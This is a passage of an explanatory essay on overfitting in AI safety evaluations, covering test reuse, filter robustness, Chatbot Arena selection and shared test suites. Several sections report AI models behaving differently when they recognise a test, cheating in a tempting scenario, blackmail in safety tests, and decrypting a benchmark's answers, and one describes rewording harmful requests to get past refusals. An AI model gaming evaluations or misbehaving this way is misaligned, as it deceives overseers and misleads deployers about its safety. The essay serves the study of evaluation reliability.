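A set of lecture slides, *(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes a trick that shows where the extra error comes from. It starts with 200 yes-or-no items whose correct answers came from coin flips, so nobody can truly do better than 50%. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, the luckiest set will score about 61%. The roughly 500 sets that scored above half are then combined by majority vote on each item. Each of those sets is right slightly more often than wrong on these items, and voting adds up the small advantages while the random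 errors mostly cancel. The vote, which is the only one of the 1,001 submissions that depends on earlier scores, will get about 90% of these items right but still only 50% of new ones.

Teams that build real products don't do this, and the evidence suggests the worst case is rare. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, entrants can submit many models and see how each scores on one test set, but a second, unused test set decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in more than 100 of these competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. One reason is that the models are similar to one another. Another, from Feldman, Frostig and Hardt's *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test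 set reuse* (2019), is that the worst case is milder when each item has many possible answers instead of two. That offers little protection to a safety suite, since most of its verdicts are pass or fail.

A bigger reason not to take much comfort from Kaggle is that its entrants see only a score, whereas a deployer normally reads the conversations that failed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the feedback from a test can take one of N values, the chance that the next system gets a misleading score is at most N times what it would be on an untouched test. A pass or fail verdict on the whole suite has two possible values and a score out of 200 has 201, but twenty full transcripts have so many that the limit is useless. The √(k/n) formula also assumes that the team sees only scores. A team with transcripts can reach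 100% after a single round, as the shop did with its twenty instructions. Some test designs, such as the Ladder mechanism for competition leaderboards, limit the feedback for this reason.

### What the system can fit itself to

New tests are the obvious remedy, and an evaluation generator can produce them with little effort. How much they help depends on what the repairs have fitted the system to: the exact test items, surface patterns in the prompts, the range of tasks in the suite, or the judge's preferences.

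The instruction about Dana's kettle fits the agent to one exact test item. Regenerating the suite fully solves this problem, because the new tests will involve other customers and kettles, and the shop will see the agent fail them at its old rate.

Surface patterns are features of the prompts that are unrelated to why a request is wrong. If most of the attacks in the suite are long and formal and most of the harmless requests are short, an agent can score well by refusing long, formal prompts. Training can tie behaviour to such features without anyone intending it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* gives the example of a model whose training examples all include an instruction to be malicious and evil. The model may learn to misbehave mainly when that instruction is present, and so look almost unchanged in a test without it. Good behaviour could depend on the wording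 of a test prompt in the same way. Regenerating the suite removes patterns that arose by chance in one batch, but not those the generator produces consistently. Switching to another generator should help more.

The range of tasks is harder to change. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents that use tools. They later added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some training prompts, and the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. For a deployer, the taxonomy sets the range of tasks, so regenerated tests will have the same gaps as the old ones.

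Finally, a system can fit the judge's preferences. If the judge is lenient toward replies that apologise and quote the refund policy, a team that keeps whichever changes raise the score will end up with an agent that does both, perhaps while paying out the $400. Kutasov and colleagues saw a related problem when they chose training examples using scores from a preference model, which rates responses during training. The result was worse than when they used a judge with specific instructions to check that the AI had resisted temptation. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those scenarios. New tests don't fix a biased judge, because the same judge will score them. The shop would need a different judge, people to read a sample of the transcripts, or a check on whether money left the account.

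*Train test split* (2025) reports a similar distinction, by the computer scientist Ben Recht, between adaptive and contextual overfitting. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too much and shows up as a worse score on a new sample of the same kind. Contextual overfitting shows up when the new data differ in some way from the old. A regenerated suite is a new sample of the same kind, so it checks well for adaptive overfitting but poorly for contextual overfitting. For example, suppose a system fails 10% of the time, both on tests in the generator's style and with real customers. If repairs remove 90% of the test failures but only 30% of the customer failures, the regenerated suite will show a 1% failure rate and customers will experience 7%.

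### Releasing whatever passes

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, reporting on the models' tests and risks. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that the testing it described could prevent the release of a misaligned model. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints (saved versions of the model during training), used the results to steer the training, and would release a checkpoint once it passed enough of them. If so, any model Anthropic released would pass, even one that had effectively memorised the test cases or a deceptive one that recognised the tests and behaved well until its release. It is then unclear why passing should count as evidence of alignment.

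A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will always end with a pass, but how informative that pass is depends on how the developer handles failures. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of the models a developer might train are aligned, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries a new idea, the model it releases has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. This takes between five and six attempts on average. According to the post, if the developer instead trains the model against the test, a model that would have been detectably misaligned is likely to become undetectably misaligned, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%.

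That last figure assumes that training against the test never makes a misaligned model aligned. Suppose instead that the developer repairs each failing model until it passes, and that this makes a share r of the failing misaligned models truly aligned. Of the 90 misaligned models, 81 fail, so the aligned share of released models is 10% + 81% × r. This is 10% if r is zero, about 50% if r is 0.5 and about 83% if r is 0.9. Repairing failures therefore gives a higher aligned share than discarding them if r is above about a half. But the developer can't learn r from the test, because every repaired model passes it. So nostalgebraist's point holds for repaired models. Passing adds no evidence that they are aligned, and any confidence has to come from other evidence that the repairs work.

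The 50% from discarding is optimistic too. The same post concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and those are twice as likely to pass, discarding raises the chance of getting an aligned model to only 2%. One commenter objects that a developer's ideas for alignment may well succeed or fail together, and discarding won't help if they all fail. Discarding is also expensive for a model developer. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* imagines training runs that cost $10 billion each, and suggests that an organisation might throw away several before abandoning the approach. The shop can throw away a set of instructions for almost nothing, but the replacements will probably run on the same few models, so they may all have the same weakness.

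Anthropic researchers who worked on the assessment disputed part of nostalgebraist's description, saying they had mostly searched for bad behaviour with adaptive attacks instead of fixed tests. They also said they had not specifically trained against some of what they found, including the blackmail. This partly answers the criticism, because a test stays informative if it doesn't guide training. One of the researchers acknowledged that the same problem arises with adaptive attacks if a developer keeps changing a model until its best attackers can no longer make it misbehave.

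Anthropic later trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not get this training. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail score would have greatly overestimated the improvement, much as nostalgebraist warned.

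Anthropic takes a more hopeful view of the cycle in a proposal called Bumpers. The company hypothesizes that a developer who keeps responding to warning signs is fairly likely, within a reasonably small number of rounds, to reach a model that no longer shows any, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. It says it is not certain of this. The hypothesis assumes that r in the calculation above is high.

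Developers also don't always keep fixing a model until it passes. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. That is closer to discarding a model than repairing it, although what OpenAI learned from the failure will presumably influence its next model.

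Nostalgebraist suggested keeping some evaluations out of the process and running them only on the final checkpoint, as a condition of release. The refund shop could do the same with 200 held-out tests, though it would need a new set each time it used the failures to fix the agent.

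## How much scores fall on tests a system has not seen

The shop can't learn how good its repairs are from a perfect score on its original 200 tests, so it needs new ones. Researchers have compared real systems' scores on original and new tests, and scores usually fall on the new ones, sometimes by more than half. But a fall doesn't prove overfitting, because the new tests may be harder.

Researchers can check whether scores fall because the new tests are harder or because the systems trained on material similar to the old ones. If the new tests are only harder, they should be harder for every system, so the systems' ranking should mostly stay the same. A better method is to keep the test the same and change only whether the system trained on similar material. Difficulty then explains little or none of the gap in scores.

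### Ten safety filters and 145 new prompts

A safety filter is a separate AI model that reads a request and decides whether to block it before the main model answers. Adding one is an obvious fix for an agent that fails its tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten free filters from companies such as Meta, Google and IBM.

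Each filter judged 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that Young created for the study. The public prompts were 500 ordinary requests and 800 that a filter should block, mostly from collections of known jailbreaks. Young hid the purpose of most of the new prompts behind a plausible setting; 47 were presented as research and 28 as ordinary corporate business. In one, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the company's vendor database. Only ten of the 145 were harmless.

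Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new prompts right. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Some of these falls come from a change in the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that lets almost everything through would score much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table remove this effect. They are estimates based on Young's published totals, assuming that each filter treated the ten new harmless prompts like the other harmless ones.

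| Filter | Score on public prompts | Score on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
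| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell by 26 points, but it caught 19% of the new harmful prompts, close to its 22% on the old ones, so nearly all of the fall comes from the change in the mix of prompts. That change explains almost none of the fall in Qwen3Guard's score.

Every filter was tested on the same 145 prompts, so if these were simply harder than the public ones, the filters should have ranked in roughly the same order on both sets. Instead, Qwen3Guard went from far ahead of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to well behind it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error with 145 prompts is about eight points either way. Something about the public prompts probably favoured Qwen3Guard.

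Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts or close variants of them. The model may instead have learned to spot openly harmful language, which most of the new prompts avoid. The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. Across all the filters, the error rate was 9–28% on the blunt requests of JailbreakBench, a well-known benchmark, but about 55% on the jailbreak collections, which were also public. Being public therefore did not make a prompt easy to catch. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, meaning that test prompts were in the training data.

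Scores can also fall for reasons other than overfitting. A set of prompts written by one person may happen to target some filters' weaknesses more than others'. Filters also differ in what they are meant to block, and one built to stop malware and weapons advice might be working as intended when it lets through the question about the vendor database. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the set-up. Young tested one such change by rewording the instructions to five filters in seven ways. Qwen3Guard's score moved by only 1.0 point, but the score of Google's ShieldGemma-2B moved by 20.7 points.

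A small fall isn't necessarily a good sign either. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right about half the time on both sets, and random guessing would have shown no fall at all. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, as did LlamaGuard-3-1B, the other filter with a small fall. Young suggests that these two may be better choices where new attacks are likely, but a business that used either would block many legitimate customers' requests.

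### The same test with different training

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) comes closer to isolating overfitting. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. For each of six datasets, Fomin compared the accuracy of a classifier trained on other prompts from that dataset with the accuracy of one trained on every dataset except that one.

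Accuracy was lower on all six datasets when the related training data was left out, by between 1.2 and 25.4 points. The largest drop was from 94.5% to 69.1%. The two measurements used somewhat different samples from each dataset, and leaving a dataset out also reduces the total amount of training data, but neither seems likely to explain a 25-point drop.

The classifiers may have learned to recognise where a prompt came from. When Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset, it was right 96.6% of the time. Knowing the source would help because several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If all the Enron emails are harmless, for example, a classifier can score well on them without learning anything about attacks. But this shortcut can't explain all of the drop in scores, since four of the six datasets contained both kinds of prompt and two of those still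 had gaps of 18 points or more.

An ordinary held-out test did not show how far a classifier's scores would fall on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin measured this with AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, but 0.912 when each dataset's prompts went to a classifier trained without that dataset. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. A deployer who regenerates a suite with the same tool is running something like the ordinary held-out test, and could be falsely reassured by a high score.

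Fixed tests also overstate how well a defence resists attackers who adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whom Fomin cites, bypassed twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to them.

### Telltale wording in safety datasets

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined the wording of two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Many of the requests contain phrases that make the harmful intent obvious, such as "without getting caught". Real attackers rarely write like this, just as someone trying to cheat the online shop would not ask for "a refund I am not entitled to".

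More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one of several near-copies will usually refuse the rest, so 520 passes are much weaker evidence than they appear.

Golchin and Wetter then removed the telltale wording from the requests while keeping their aim and details, and tried both versions on ten models. On AdvBench, the original requests succeeded 3.86% of the time on average and the reworded ones 87.54%. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. It rose about as much on StrongREJECT, a related dataset not used to design the method.

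These results are good evidence that the low original rates depended on wording. The reworded requests sought the same harmful help and were harder only because the harm was less obvious. Recognising such harm is a large part of what a safety test should measure. An AI judge decided whether each answer was both unsafe and usable. It may have counted some answers that a careful person would consider harmless, but it would have had to be wrong about most of the answers it counted to explain a rise this large.

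The study does not show that any developer tuned a model to AdvBench, because any model that has learned to refuse openly criminal language would probably show the same pattern. The tested models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the newest, so current rates may differ. But a deployer who sees an attack success rate of 4% on one of these datasets should not assume that attackers will succeed at that rate.

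### Selection on a shared leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that the industry follows closely. The ranking measures popularity rather than safety, but it provides the best-documented case of companies choosing their best result on a shared test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the organisers about how rarely its models appeared.

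The researchers tested how much a company can gain by submitting several versions and hiding the lower scores. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is due to chance and is well within the margin of error of roughly 20 points on each score, but a company that can hide the lower score still benefits from it. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that difference may be real. The paper also simulates the effect of choosing among many versions, but its figures are inconsistent (about 100 points for ten versions in one place, about 50 points for twenty in another), so the experiments with real models are a better guide. Their results are consistent with the calculation for the shop's 50 configurations, in which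 the top score overstates the winner's quality.

Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, the version trained without Arena data beat a reference model 23.5% of the time. The version whose training data was 70% Arena conversations won 49.9% of the time. The two versions scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (66.5% and 65.9%).

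The researchers interpret this as overfitting, but the evidence is mixed. The model clearly became better at the kind of question Arena users ask, and a company whose customers ask similar questions would benefit. MMLU tests something quite different, so the improvement could be real even though the MMLU score stayed flat, but the flat score does mean that a buyer who reads the Arena score as a measure of general quality would be misled.

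Chatbot Arena gets new questions every day, but some repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found duplicate or nearly duplicate prompts in about 20% of the conversations they examined, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. A company with access to one month's questions can therefore prepare for some of the next month's.

Selection is hard to detect from outside when a company runs its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some experts wondered whether OpenAI had raised scores for GPT-6 Astra by rerunning evaluations under different conditions, though this was only a suspicion. The two Stanford researchers it quoted, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that OpenAI's documentation for one internal test omitted the number of test items.

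### Image tests that survived years of reuse

The main evidence against widespread overfitting comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving their models' scores on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

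Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. But the models mostly kept their order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The newest models lost the least. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because they had had the most opportunity to adapt. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old test had been reused.

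This agreed with an earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and with a retest on handwritten digits that Mania and colleagues cite. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. *The Ladder* (2015) had already described a photo-quality contest with about 1,800 submissions in which the leading 50 did slightly worse on the public test, whose scores entrants could see, than on the private one.

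One exception came in a contest to detect the Higgs boson, where a team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows large gaps between public and private scores in several other competitions. Overfitting was possible throughout, but most entrants did little of it.

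Safety suites are probably less robust than these tests, partly because they are smaller. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images and the photo contest's public test had 3,600, while the shop has 200 cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that overfitting can be severe on small samples even with the Ladder, a scoring method designed to prevent it. Small tests can also get heavy use. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

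Narrow repairs are also much easier to make to an AI agent than to an image model. A shop can add a sentence about one customer's kettle to its agent's instructions, whereas getting an image model to recognise one more photo of a dog usually requires changing how it handles dogs in general.

The biggest difference is that, at least in these studies, nobody chooses photographs to defeat an image classifier once it is in use. Recht and colleagues measured average performance on more images of the same sort. If the refund agent handles 99% of attacks correctly, people seeking fraudulent refunds will look for the attacks in the other 1% and repeat them. A suite could therefore predict results on similar tests very well and still predict fraud losses poorly.

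Recht and colleagues rebuilt an existing test by its original procedure and checked whether the systems still ranked in the same order. None of the safety studies above did this. Doing it for a popular safety suite would help show whether scores fall because of overfitting or because the new prompts are harder.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested even when the test is new. If it behaves differently when it does, its scores on old and new tests may match and still misrepresent how it behaves in real use, as happened with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

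Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 conversations from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no sign of test awareness to close to American levels within months.

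The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), describes a situation designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.

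In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one shifted results substantially in opposite directions. This may help reconcile the two studies, because the line peralice added also named what the benchmark measured.

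*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or blatant hazards may have caused both the suspicion and the care. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing to pour a liquid might be correct, then poured it anyway.

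Developers have begun to report more about models' awareness of being tested, but not always what deployers need. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for this awareness. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

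Recognizing a test can also let a model find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, during a test of web research, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Deployers whose agents can browse the web have to consider this possibility if their vendor publishes the test suite.

The shop doesn't know how far its test results are off, or even in which direction. Its agent might be more careful with a generated customer than with a real one, or it might misread the purpose of a test and do worse. The shop can check by comparing the test results with a sample of real conversations about similar requests, roughly as Hsu and Arnesen did.

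### Deployers who tune to a vendor's suite

None of these studies followed a company that repaired its agent until it passed a vendor's suite and then tried the agent on independent tests. Direct evidence seems to be missing, so any estimate of how much deployers overfit has to rely on comparisons with filters, leaderboards and developers' own models.

Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Such scores could also mean the benchmark is too easy. Microsoft's bank-support demonstration comes closest to measuring how much scores fall on unseen tests, but the same generator wrote the tests used before and after the repairs.

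A proper study could be simple. Researchers could take agents that deployers have already repaired with one vendor's tool and run the versions from before and after the repairs on another vendor's tests for the same policies. If the failure rate fell from 10% to zero on the original suite but only from 10% to 7% on the other vendor's tests, most of the improvement would not have carried over. Both versions would face the same new tests, so harder questions alone would be a less plausible explanation than when a single version scores worse on a new suite.

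## What happens when many deployers miss the same attacks

Held-out tests can show a deployer that its repairs were too narrow, but they can't reveal a kind of attack that neither the old tests nor the new ones include, such as instructions hidden in delivery notes. If many deployers rely on the same suite, their tests all miss the same kind of attack.

Testing is a monoculture when many deployers rely on the same suite, or on suites from one generator. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a large area planted with one crop. Suites from one generator usually share a model, instructions and a judge, even when the deployers' policies differ. Relying on the same suite leaves the same weaknesses undiscovered. This is a separate problem from building on the same model, which tends to give deployers' agents the same weaknesses. A bank and a shop can run on one model and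 test it with different suites, or run on different models and use the same suite.

### A thousand deployers and one missing attack

Suppose 1,000 deployers each use a suite that has a 10% chance of omitting a given type of attack. On average, 100 of them will not have tested for it. That average is the same whether the suites are written independently or everyone uses the same one, but the risk of a very bad outcome differs. With independent suites, the number stays near 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so it will almost never exceed 130. With one shared suite, there is a 90% chance that everyone has tested for the attack and a 10% chance that nobody has.

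If each untested deployer loses $5,000, the average total loss is $500,000 whether deployers share a suite or use independent ones. But one failure at 1,000 companies is probably worse than ten separate failures at 100 companies each, because the same few specialists and insurers have to handle every case at once. With independent suites, about 900 deployers have already tested for the attack and could help the rest.

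The 10% chance is also for a single type of attack. If there are 50 types, a shared suite will omit five on average and has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of omitting at least one. So there is almost certainly some type of attack that none of the 1,000 deployers has tested for.

An attacker can look for the gaps that deployers share. Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo are open source, so an attacker can run them and see what they leave out. An evaluation generator is harder to study because each deployer gets different tests, but an attacker could give the same tool a similar policy and look for gaps in the tests it writes. Once attackers choose their attacks this way, the averages for shared and independent suites are no longer equal. With a shared suite, an attacker who picks an omitted type faces 1,000 untested agents. With independent suites, even the most neglected of the 50 types would be untested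 at only about 121 deployers (100 + 2.25 × 9.5, as with the best of 50 configurations), and the attacker would have to find out which ones.

Not every untested agent is vulnerable, and sharing a model affects whether agents are vulnerable to the same attacks. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being vulnerable to the attack, and deployers who test for it always fix the problem. For an attack picked at random, the average number of exposed agents is 30 in all four cases below.

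| | Unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent suites | About 30 agents exposed | 30% chance of about 100 exposed, otherwise none |
| One shared suite | 10% chance of about 300 exposed, otherwise none | 3% chance of all 1,000 exposed, otherwise none |

### Why a second vendor helps less than expected

Buying a second suite probably protects a deployer less than it would if the vendors' omissions were unrelated, because some attacks are harder to think of than others and both vendors are more likely to miss those. If the omissions were unrelated, two vendors that each miss 10% of attack types would both miss only 1%. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences for a similar problem, in which several teams independently write the same program and the programs fail on the same inputs.

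Applied to test suites, the argument goes as follows. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen suite misses a particular type of attack. Two suites written independently will both miss that type with probability θ². The chance that both miss an attack of random type is the average of θ² over all the types, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

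If the probability of missing an attack has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04 across attacks, the share that both vendors miss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Adding the second vendor reduces the share of missed attacks from 10% to 5%, not to the 1% expected if the vendors' misses were independent.

These numbers would arise if every suite caught the same 80% of attack types and each missed a random half of the remaining 20%. A third vendor would then reduce the share that everyone misses to 2.5%, compared with 0.1% if the vendors' misses were independent. In the worst case, every vendor misses the same 10% of attack types because they are so obscure, and a second suite adds nothing.

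The variance of 0.04 is only an illustration. Popov and Littlewood (2004) set out the derivation in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* and call the model essentially conceptual, because its quantities are difficult to estimate. No one seems to have estimated them for AI safety suites.

Popov and Littlewood also describe a later version of the model, in which teams deliberately use different methods to write their programs. It replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' values of θ, which can be negative. Suppose an AI generator misses half of one 20% of attack types, while a suite based on fraud investigators' case files misses half of a different 20%. No attack is hard for both, so together they miss nothing, compared with the 1% that independence predicts. The shop should therefore care more about how a second vendor writes its tests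 than about whether it is a different company. Two generators that use the same model and the same lists of known jailbreaks may be close to the worst case.

Using a shared suite also makes agents' remaining failures more alike. In Popov and Littlewood's model, perfect repairs remove every failure the suite exposes, so all the programs tested on it then fail only on inputs outside it. Each program becomes more reliable, but the programs may become less diverse.

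### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment on this problem is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and using the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. To check whether they do, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification, then ran them on a million inputs that simulated real use.

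On average, the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But they failed together more often than chance could explain, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, in groups of three versions, a majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been at most about 0.00015% (3 × 0.0007²), nearly 500 times lower than a single version's.

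Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students disputed the result. They blamed inadequate testing and casual programming by students, and said UCLA's experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments with published failure rates had higher rates than their own, and that no UCLA experiment had tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. A later study of 20 programs, led by Eckhardt at NASA with one of the critics on the team, also rejected independence.

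Knight and Leveson seem to have been right about independence. The critics could still be right that better methods reduce the overlap, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that showed this. They claimed their result only for the one program they studied.

In a study of eight versions of another program, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest in their reply that people who write test data often make the same mistakes as programmers. If AI models are similar, a model that writes tests will tend to overlook the situations that the agent's model handles badly.

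### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

AI models make many of the same mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. This agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for which company made them.

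Some of this agreement has causes other than shared training. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and an error in the answer key would make several good models look wrong in the same way. But when two test generators miss the same attack, it makes no difference to the shop whether they had the same training or the attack was easy to overlook.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, and good models should all rank them low, but the 20 rankings were still far from independent.

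The problem may be getting worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure allows for the fact that accurate models agree more often anyway. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.)

They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's free-text answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges showed this tendency even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to judges accepting wrong answers when they would have made the same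 mistake. A judge that misreads the shop's refund policy will therefore pass an agent that misreads it in the same way.

Following the majority of several judges doesn't always help. If three independent judges each have a 60% chance of passing a subtle failure, the majority will pass it about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee similarly asked whether adding versions of a program always makes failure less likely. Adding test suites is safer in this respect, because only one suite needs to catch an attack.

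All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither study asked models to write attacks. The most direct evidence about test writing comes from the political-bias experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which models from four companies all wrote very few questions about culture.

### What different scanners covered in 2024

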